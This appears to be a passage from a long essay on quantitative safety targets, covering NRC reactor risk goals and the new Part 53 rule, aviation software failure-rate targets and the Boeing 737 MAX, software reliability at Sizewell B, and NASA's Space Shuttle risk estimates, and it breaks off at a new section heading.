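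In 1997 the staff proposed the large early release frequency (LERF) as a replacement. It covers major releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate effectively, and so could cause prompt health effects. This time the staff derived the limit from the goal it was meant to serve, using existing PRA results to find the value needed to meet the QHO for prompt deaths without undue conservatism, which was one in 100,000. The older measure remained in use for reviews of new designs, and in 2012 the Commission decided that new plants should switch to LERF by the time they first load fuel.

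### Screening a new requirement for existing plants

The NRC may order an existing plant to make any change necessary for adequate protection. For most other improvements, its "backfit rule" requires a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost. The rule gives no number for "substantial". Since 1995 the staff have usually decided whether an increase is substantial by estimating how much the proposed requirement would reduce core damage frequency, and how likely the containment is to fail early in those accidents.

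Suppose the NRC is considering whether to require an extra power supply for emergency cooling, and analysts expect it to cut the core damage frequency (CDF) of a typical plant from 6 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. A reduction of 10 in 100,000 or more would clearly be substantial. This reduction is only 2 in 100,000, but the proposal still goes on to a full comparison of costs and benefits if containment would fail early in 30% of the accidents the power supply prevents. If containment would fail early in only 5% of them, managers decide whether to continue. If the figure were 5% and the CDF reduction were only 0.5 in 100,000, the staff would normally drop the proposal.

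In the next stage, analysts put a value on the radiation exposure that the change would prevent. If the accidents would expose people within 50 miles to an average of 1 million person-rem, and the plant will run for another 30 years, the calculation is:

0.00002 × 30 × 1,000,000 = 600 person-rem

At the NRC's current value of $5,200 per person-rem, the health benefit is about $3.1 million before discounting. Analysts then add the avoided property damage and clean-up costs, which would have to be large for a $10 million power supply to pass.

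After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the staff used the QHOs in two important decisions: whether plants should move spent fuel out of cooling pools sooner, and whether certain reactors should have filters on their containment vents. NRC's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics* cites both as examples of the QHOs' growing role. In each case the calculated risk to individuals was far below the QHOs, and the Commission did not require the change. The cost estimates also counted against both proposals and might have been enough by themselves.

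### Approving a change at one plant

Companies began to use the numbers for individual plants after the NRC asked them, in 1988, to look for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents. The NRC did not require a probabilistic risk assessment, but most companies had done one by 1995, though the quality varied. They wanted to use the results to justify changes to their licences. The NRC explained how in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174.

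For example, a company might ask to keep an emergency generator out of service for 14 days at a time instead of three. Suppose that the plant's CDF is normally 4 in 100,000 per year, that it rises to 14 in 100,000 while the generator is unavailable, and that the change would add 11 days of repairs a year. The average increase is then:

(11 / 365) × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000003, or 3 in a million per year

The guide treats an increase of less than 1 in a million as very small. The NRC will consider an increase of between 1 and 10 in a million if the plant's total CDF is below 100 in a million, and normally refuses larger increases. This plant's total would be 43 in a million, so it qualifies. A similar test applies to LERF, with thresholds ten times lower. If 5% of the additional accidents cause a large early release, the increase is 0.15 in a million, which is acceptable as long as the total is below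 10 in a million. The company must also comply with the regulations, preserve defence in depth and safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change.

The result is fairly robust to errors in the PRA. If every frequency were doubled, the increase would be 6 in a million and the total 86 in a million, and the request would still qualify. If every frequency were tripled, the total would be about 130 in a million. A plant above 100 in a million does not break any rule, but the NRC expects its operator to propose only changes that do not increase risk. The company requesting the change also produces the estimate, so the NRC has to review the quality of the PRA as well as its result.

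This use of the numbers is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier position. As late as 1995, the Commission stated in its policy on PRA that the safety goals were not for plant-specific applications. Travers acknowledged that applying risk information to individual plants was a significant policy choice. The Commission avoided an outright contradiction because the company chooses whether to ask for such a change, and the goals remain non-binding.

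### Land contamination and the unrevised policy

None of the goals limits how much land an accident may contaminate. The advisory committee had raised the issue of losing farmland and aquifers in 1980, but proposed no figure because it had no sound basis for one. In 1997 the staff pointed to Chernobyl as evidence that contaminated land could be a major part of the harm from an accident. In 2000 they recommended against a numerical goal because their computer models predicted contamination poorly at long distances. They suggested stating instead that there should be "no adverse impact on the environment". The Commission preferred to say only that it would consider the need to minimise such impacts.

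The omission affects the risk estimates. Travers noted that after a large release, much of the population's radiation dose would come from contaminated ground and food, and that evacuation and land-use restrictions strongly affect the size of that dose. Analysts therefore predict fewer cancer deaths when the authorities abandon more land. An accident can also be a national disaster without adding to the count of prompt deaths. At Fukushima, more than 150,000 people left their homes and nobody died of acute radiation sickness.

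In 2012, after Fukushima, the NRC staff offered the Commission three options, ranging from no change to exploring a separate policy, modelled on the safety goals, for property damage. Most of the advisory committee wanted to explore the new policy, while three members preferred to improve the existing guidance on costs and benefits. The Commission chose to improve the guidance, and wrote that economic consequences should not be "equivalent in regulatory character" to matters of adequate protection. Contamination therefore counts as a cost in the second stage of the backfit test, but a proposal that mainly protects land may not reach that stage.

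The staff also tried to update the 1986 policy. They proposed adding the objectives for core damage and large early releases and deleting the large-release guideline. At a public workshop in 1999, a representative of the campaign group Public Citizen feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, and doubted that PRAs were valid. Industry representatives objected that making the core-damage figure a full safety goal would create a new and much more conservative standard. The staff kept the figure as a subsidiary objective. Travers (2001) submitted a complete draft in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. The draft called the numbers "aiming points" and repeated that the goals were not limits. The Commission declined to issue it and asked for a more significant revision once the NRC had made further progress with its new uses of risk estimates. The policy has not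 changed since 1986, so it still omits the two numbers that the staff use most.

### Calculated and observed core damage

Most published CDF estimates for US plants are below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a typical figure is a few in 100,000. The accident record is a rough check on them. The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, including about 5,000 in the United States. The observed rate depends on which accidents people count:

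| Accidents counted | Number | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Three Mile Island | 1 | 2.0 | 0.05 to 11 |
| World: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 4.4 |
| World: the same, with three damaged reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 5.8 |
| World: the same five reactors and six earlier accidents | 11 | 5.5 | 2.7 to 9.8 |

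The ranges assume that accidents are independent and equally likely in every reactor-year. This is wrong for the three reactors at Fukushima, because the same tsunami disabled them all. The six earlier accidents damaged fuel at Fermi 1 in Michigan, Chapelcross in Scotland, Lucens in Switzerland, Bohunice in Czechoslovakia and, twice, Saint-Laurent in France. Most damaged only a small part of the core, and all involved designs unlike those in use in the United States today. In 2012 a group led by Jos Lelieveld at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted only Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors, leaving out Three Mile Island, which released little radioactivity. That count gave one major accident in about 3,600 reactor-years.

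People who defend the lower estimates would also exclude Chernobyl, because US regulators would not have licensed its Soviet design, and they point out that plants have improved since 1979. These arguments have some merit, but almost every serious accident has an unusual cause and leads to improvements, so anyone who excludes accidents on those grounds will always end up with an accident count close to zero.

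If the true worldwide rate were 3 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more separate accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be only about 2%. The average reactor was therefore probably more dangerous than typical US estimates suggest. Before 2011, analysts assessing Fukushima had concentrated on failures inside the plant and given little attention to flooding. The US record alone is consistent with the US estimates, since a rate of 3 per 100,000 gives a 14% chance of at least one accident in 5,000 reactor-years.

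US plants have run for about 4,000 reactor-years since August 1986 without severe core damage. By the rule of three, this record excludes, at 95% confidence, only rates above 7.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year, well above the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the fleet meets the benchmark would take 30,000 reactor-years without severe core damage, or more than 300 years with the 94 reactors now in service.

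### Applicants' own risk measures in the 2026 rule

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules for new kinds of reactor. The core-damage figure does not suit all of them, because in some designs the fuel is molten in normal operation. The staff therefore put the QHOs themselves into a draft of the new rule, known as Part 53. They argued that the older rules protect the public through many detailed requirements whose combined effect is known to be adequate. Part 53 would replace many of these with broader performance standards, and the staff wanted a fixed limit on total risk to ensure the result was equally safe.

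Many outside groups objected. *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* (Stein, 2022) argued that the risks are too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the background death rate. The Breakthrough Institute, where Stein works, made the same case in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*, which concluded that nobody could comply with the draft because it required real-time measurement of effects too small to measure. The objection is weaker if the QHOs are compared with calculated risks, as the NRC had always done.

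Commissioner Annie Caputo objected to the limits on legal and policy grounds. In *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, she deleted them because they conflicted with the 1990 decision and the 1995 policy on PRA. She also argued that the NRC must consider costs whenever it requires more than adequate protection, which a fixed risk limit would not allow.

The Commission removed the QHOs from the draft in March 2024. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2024) records its instructions that each applicant should propose its own measure of the plant's total risk, covering all hazards and operating conditions as far as practicable, and explain the method and main assumptions. The Commission did not want companies to have to show continuously that they met the measure, and it told the staff to explore ways to stop them from changing it without approval. Meeting the measure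 would not prove that a plant was adequately protected.

The NRC published the final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), on 30 March, and it took effect on 29 April. *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires an applicant's analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "risk performance objectives". These must be acceptable to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety", but the section contains no numbers. Unlike the 1986 policy, which set numbers that no plant was obliged to meet, Part 53 requires applicants to meet an objective but does not specify what it is.

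Several people who commented on the proposal disliked this. One wanted a set of numbers for acceptable risk. Another thought the requirement was so subjective that it would be harder to ensure new reactors were as safe as existing ones. A third predicted that applicants would fall back on the QHOs, because the NRC had needed years to develop its own measures and no company could get a new one approved within a single application. In its reply, the NRC (2026) described the QHOs as one acceptable approach and denied that they would become compulsory in practice. It also changed the proposal to let applicants evaluate risk with systematic methods other than PRA.

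The prediction seems plausible as long as the QHOs are the best-established option. An applicant who chooses them knows the NRC accepts the numbers, while one who proposes a different measure has to defend both the measure and the result. The NRC has begun to describe alternatives in a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and invited comments until 21 September.

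## Failure-rate targets for software in aircraft and in a British reactor

Analysts can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves will fail from records of how such parts have worn out. Software fails instead when it receives a combination of inputs that its designers handled wrongly, and there may be no record of that failure until the first accident. Aircraft makers and reactor builders still came to rely on software for functions whose failure could kill many people. Aviation regulators kept their numerical target but left software faults out of the calculation. British nuclear regulators limited the reliability that anyone could claim for software and expected designers to make up the difference with other equipment.

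### The origin of one in a billion

Aviation regulators want each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces this figure to the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as AC 25.1309-1B, British officials in the 1960s started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents, so they allowed systems one in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

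10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The equal shares saved engineers from adding up the probabilities of every hazard on the aircraft, but also meant that nobody had to check the total. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, would have three times the failure rate originally allowed for systems. The FAA also accepts calculated values up to about three times the limit, which could bring that aircraft's total to 9 catastrophic failures in 10 million hours, nearly the accident rate the officials started from. Most failure conditions are probably well below the limit, but the target does not guarantee it.

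Fatal airliner accidents are now much rarer than one per million hours, so the same steps would give a stricter figure today. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it considers aircraft designed under this guidance acceptably safe. It does not regard the values as goals or forecasts for the accident rate.

### How the number affects hardware

The target clearly affects the design of equipment that breaks down at random. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours. Two independent computers would both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which is ten times as often as the target allows. With three computers, all three would fail together once in a trillion hours, so the designer has a reason to fit a third.

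The number also affects maintenance, because a backup can fail without anyone noticing. The FAA suggests a probability of at most one in 1,000 that such a hidden failure is present. If a backup valve fails once in a million hours, mechanics must check it at least every 1,000 hours to stay within that limit. The equipment it backs up may then fail no more than once in a million hours, since 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

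A separate rule forbids designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, even if engineers calculate that the failure is extremely unlikely. The rule protects against errors in the failure rates. The FAA treats a low calculated probability as only part of the evidence that a design complies.

These calculations assume that the computers fail independently, but a single software fault can make all three fail if they run the same program. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes stopped working, so the pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The fault had not appeared in more than 8.7 million previous flights with this software. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only failure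 rates above one in 2.9 million flights at 95% confidence.

### Levels of rigour in place of a software failure rate

The FAA accepts that engineers cannot test complex systems in every possible state. Applicants may instead use "development assurance", a planned process of specifying, reviewing and testing a system to find and correct errors. For software, the FAA recognises the industry standard DO-178C. Developers first classify the worst failure to which a program could contribute. This normally determines the program's level, and the level determines how many objectives they must meet:

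| Worst failure | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
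| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 | 0 |

The limits in the table apply to the failure condition, not to the software. Higher levels require more thorough testing. Suppose a program should sound a warning when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. A single test with the aircraft low and the gear up might do this. At level B, the tests must also produce both outcomes, warning and no warning, so the developers might add a test with the aircraft high and the gear down. A program that ignores altitude would pass both tests. At level A, developers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they would also test the program with the aircraft high and the gear up, and discover the mistake.

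DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any software level because, in the standard's words as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, existing prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini had found almost the same explanation in earlier versions of the standard. They summarised the position as demanding a very low failure probability that nobody can prove, then certifying the software on other, insufficient grounds. Some readers called this a caricature. Others used the same arguments to defend the standard, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right not to ask for it.

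In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating rigorous development as evidence that a program may be free of dangerous faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate, because good practice aims to remove faults altogether. If assessors could justify 90% confidence that a program has no such fault, the chance that it would ever cause a catastrophe would be at most 10%, however long it stayed in service. The 10⁻⁹ target allows about the same chance over the life of a large fleet.

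Even ninety per cent confidence, which sounds much easier to justify than one failure in a billion hours, would need evidence about how often rigorous development succeeds, and little exists. Littlewood and Strigini noted, for example, that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

### Why debugging and extra versions do not help

Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid centuries of testing by studying how a program improves as they repair it. They used an earlier experiment in which researchers tested six programs and removed the bugs one by one. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted these results with a curve in which each repair made failures about four times rarer, then extended the curve to the reliability an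 aircraft would need.

A control program that processes ten inputs per second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. To keep the probability of failure per mission to one in a billion, it must fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs. According to the fitted curve, engineers would reach that rate after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

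Littlewood and Strigini explained why software reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing each one removes a smaller part of the remaining risk. A repair can also introduce a new fault. For one command-and-control system, almost 12 times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

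Their 50:50 rule for a reviewer with no prior opinion comes from a more general formula. Suppose failures occur at an unknown constant rate λ, and the reviewer's initial opinion about λ follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is:

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For the reviewer with no prior opinion, they used a version that reduces to:

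R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This reviewer should give the software a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the reviewer should give it a 99% chance of surviving another ten hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million.

That initial confidence might come from the developers' record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the reviewer again starts with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, leaving an 8% chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone has established that those succeeded.

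Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cited an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing can easily miss this dependence. Butler and Finelli imagined three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with joint failures once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed the versions failed independently would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

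All these arguments concern software that may contain unknown faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought mathematical proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood programs. But a proof covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so software can follow its specification exactly and still cause a crash if engineers specified the wrong behaviour.

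### How the Boeing 737 MAX avoided the strictest limit

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In each crash, one sensor gave false readings and MCAS, working as Boeing had specified, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

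Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. It classified an unwanted activation during manoeuvres outside normal flight as hazardous, the next category up. Neither category was subject to the 10⁻⁹ limit or the ban on catastrophic single failures, so MCAS could depend on one sensor at a time.

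The fleet had flown between one and two million hours by the second crash. The accident rate was therefore at least a thousand times higher than the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, but several times lower than the limit for a major one, which is one in 100,000 hours. So even an accurate estimate of how often the sensor would fail could have met the limit Boeing was using.

The official reviews focused on how Boeing had reached its classification. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail's movement but had not simulated the sensor failure that caused it. In the real flights, that failure also produced a shaking control column and several other warnings, which made the problem harder to diagnose. Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines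 but wrong.

An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's overall effect hard to recognise. During development, Boeing had roughly quadrupled how far one activation could move the tail. In 2020 a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

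The committee also published an FAA risk estimate, made after the first crash, of about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA had reminded pilots how to respond, and despite the estimate it left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a fix.

Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA revised its guidance accordingly. The FAA now tells applicants to consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, and not to use pilots as a substitute for proper design. But it still considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. If pilots can be expected to recognise a failure and can deal with it without excessive workload, the analysis may assume that they succeed.

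This assumption can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 hours and is catastrophic only if the pilots mishandle it. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they may mishandle it no more than once in 10,000 times. If they mishandle it once in 100 times, the true rate is 100 times the limit, but the analyst never has to state either figure.

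### What the flying record supports

Aircraft built under this system have an excellent safety record, but the record provides little evidence about whether individual failure conditions meet the target. If 1,000 aircraft fly a total of 100 million hours over 30 years without a particular catastrophic failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is still 3 in 100 million hours, 30 times the target.

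A British government study group reached a similar conclusion about safety-critical computers in general. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, reported that such computers had been successful in service, but considered the operating record far too short to show that any of them was free from potentially catastrophic design faults.

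The record is better evidence for the whole approach to certification than for the 10⁻⁹ target. Aircraft makers worked to that target while also following the single-failure rule, developing software rigorously, training pilots and learning from accidents. No comparable fleet used the same practices without the target. The FAA credits fail-safe design combined with judgement and numerical guidance.

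Nobody calculates a failure rate for aircraft software, so a calculated rate cannot explain the success of the development levels. The target may still help indirectly by giving engineers a reason to identify catastrophic failures early and treat them differently. The 737 MAX did not get that benefit because Boeing had classified the failure as less severe than catastrophic.

### Sizewell B and its second protection system

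Sizewell B, a reactor on England's east coast that opened in 1995, was the first in Britain to rely on software for its main protection system. When sensors detect a dangerous condition, a protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. It acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand. Littlewood and Strigini put the requirement for the whole protection system at one failure in 10 million demands.

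The reactor's designers planned two protection systems. A minister told Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a non-computerised secondary system would also protect against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

An illustration explains why the backup could leave out the rarest faults. Suppose the designers want each type of fault to lead to an unprotected accident no more than once in 10 million years. A fault that occurs every year needs protection that fails only once in 10 million demands. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 years needs protection that fails once in 10,000 demands, which the computer might provide alone. For the yearly fault, the computer could be combined with a backup that fails once in 1,000 demands:

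0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million

Nuclear Electric, the operator, initially sought to claim a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands for the computer system alone, but reportedly relied in the end on a weaker claim of one in 1,000. Supporting the original claim through testing at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure, while the weaker claim takes about 4,600.

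Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, reported that the factor limiting the reliability claim was the rate analysts had assigned to common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several channels. The final figure therefore depended mainly on a judgement about shared faults, including design mistakes. Equipment breakdowns were a smaller obstacle because the primary system had four channels and needed only two to agree before it acted, so it could tolerate the loss of any two. If each channel independently failed once in 1,000 demands, three or more would fail together about four times in a billion demands.

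Hansard's *Sizewell B* records another minister's assurance that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the computer system operate until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. The company reviewed the software extensively. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes a mathematical analysis of the finished code using MALPAS, a tool that examines a program without running it and can check it against its specification. Nuclear Electric's engineers also developed a way to check that the program stored in the memory chips matched the source code. Without that check, analysing the source code would have shown little about the installed system.

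Nuclear Electric also tested the system with simulated reactor faults. Such tests need a second program or model to determine the correct response, and a mistake in it can hide a real failure or produce a false one. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the expected responses had become more important.

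The calculation for the two systems together also depends on independence. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, studied how to combine the failure probabilities of two software channels when an assessor cannot be certain that they fail independently. Some demands may simply be difficult for any designer. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on 1% of those and on no others. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 demands. Independence would imply a joint failure once in 100 million, but the true figure is:

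0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

The non-computerised backup at Sizewell B reduced this problem because its designers could not make the same programming mistakes. They could still have misunderstood the reactor in the same way as the main system's designers, or chosen sensors that fail under the same conditions. If the backup had also used software, the combined claim would have been harder to defend. The 1998 study group regarded extremely high reliability claims as "not believable" if they depended on two software systems failing completely independently.

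The plant's operation since 1995 adds very little evidence about the computer system's reliability. If a protection system receives one real demand a year, 30 years without a failure would rule out only failure probabilities above about one in ten per demand, at 95% confidence. The case for the computer system therefore still rests on how engineers built, analysed and tested it. The reliability target's most visible effect was to give Nuclear Electric a reason to pay for a second protection system that used different technology.

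### Claim limits in British nuclear guidance

By 1991, British regulators had drafted a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) keeps that figure as the best that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. Because it is a claim limit, stronger evidence does not normally justify a lower figure. The guide says that advances in software engineering may one day support a lower failure probability.

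Without a robust justification, the guide allows a claim of only about three failures in ten demands. To claim higher reliability, a company must show "production excellence" through good design practice, quality management and comprehensive testing. Independent specialists must then examine the finished system and the way it was produced, preferably using different methods. Finding many faults casts doubt on the production process, even if the developers correct every one.

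ONR highly recommends statistical testing but expects most of the case to rest on other evidence. It also tries to stop companies from multiplying the failure rates of several weak systems to claim a low combined rate. If three minor computer systems each failed in three out of ten demands, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together in 2.7% of demands. ONR's guide limits the combined claim to about 10% because the systems may share faults that are hard to detect.

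This approach removes much of the incentive to produce an impressive reliability figure. A company that needs a failure rate of one in 10 million demands cannot justify it by arguing at greater length that one computer is reliable. It has to add other protection. Where the most important safety functions require diverse systems and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without one. The study group led by Littlewood and colleagues supported this general approach in 1998, advising that safety cases should not depend on more software reliability than anyone can demonstrate.

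The limit is itself a judgement, however. Littlewood and Strigini objected when people credited them with a universal limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000. They thought it absurd to apply the same limit to a protection system, which might need only a few lines of code, and to air traffic control, which involves a huge network of interacting programs. A fixed limit also gives companies less reason to improve software that already reaches it, or to develop better evidence.

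The limit still influences designs. The protection system proposed for the next British reactor type, the UK EPR, needed a failure probability of at most one in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. After British regulators questioned how far the design relied on computers, its developers added a non-computerised safety system.

Two of these reactors are under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, using methods similar to those at Sizewell B but on a larger scale. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* described the planned analysis as the largest formal proof yet attempted with MALPAS. In March 2024 inspectors visited a facility in Erlangen, Germany, where the supplier Framatome was testing the main protection system. ONR (2024) noted that testing played a significant role in the safety justification.

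Aircraft designers cannot copy this solution completely. A reactor's backup usually has to recognise a few dangerous conditions, shut the reactor down and keep it cool. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, so a backup for its flight controls must keep flying it until it lands. A simpler backup is easier to trust but can do less of that job.

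## NASA's risk figures for the Space Shuttle and for commercial crew capsules

In the early 1980s, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights killed everyone on board. The managers faced no limit on the reliability they could claim, such as the one British nuclear regulators set for companies' computers. When NASA later hired companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it set a numerical target for the risk and used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to judge whether they met it. NASA's experience gives some support to two criticisms of such targets, that they create false precision and that they lead people to improve the number instead of the safety.

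### The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Shuttle Challenger's breakup after launch in January 1986. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compares the risk estimates he had heard within NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at roughly 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

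The managers had no PRA to support their figure. NASA had stopped calculating overall accident probabilities during the Apollo programme because the results were alarmingly high. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, looked at earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters, and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Even if each booster failed only once in 1,000 flights, the two together would have destroyed a Shuttle about once every 500 flights.

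In a 1985 document on the safety of launching plutonium power supplies, NASA dismissed the record of earlier rockets because they had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, it argued, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA added that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman pointed out that the engineers judged the risk to be far higher than the managers did, and that NASA was itself relying on history when it cited its past success. That history was also too short to show that the risk was low, since the 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger's last could rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight.

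NASA officials treated damage as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, although the design did not allow for any erosion. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring did not fail until it was cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to claiming a safety factor for a bridge after one of its beams had cracked a third of the way through under normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

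### Comparing the estimates with the flights

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68, with a 95% confidence range from 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, as managers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record therefore rules out the managers' estimate and is consistent with the engineers'.

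The risk per flight varied widely around this average over time. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used their latest PRA and 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. collectSPACE gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. At those rates, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was 2.6, and the chance of losing no more than one Shuttle was about 25%. By this calculation, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also too low, by a factor of about ten.

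Calculating the Space Shuttle's risk did not keep NASA from underestimating it. Spaceflight Now's *NASA review clears SpaceX crew capsule for first astronaut mission* (2020) cites Bill Gerstenmaier, a former head of human spaceflight at NASA, who said that engineers had calculated a risk of between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 for the Shuttle's first flight in 1981. Gerstenmaier put the true risk of that flight at 1 in 12. The later estimate also comes from a model, and the analysts who produced it knew which parts had failed, so it does not show what a careful analyst could have predicted in 1981.

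Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps rather than steadily with each flight. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. It fell substantially only after the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia made those causes obvious, and it sometimes rose when NASA traded safety margin for performance. By the end of the programme, NASA put the risk at about 1 in 90. Successful flights did not by themselves make the Shuttle safer, although officials at flight reviews often cited them as a reason to accept the same risk again.

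### Where the 1-in-270 requirement came from

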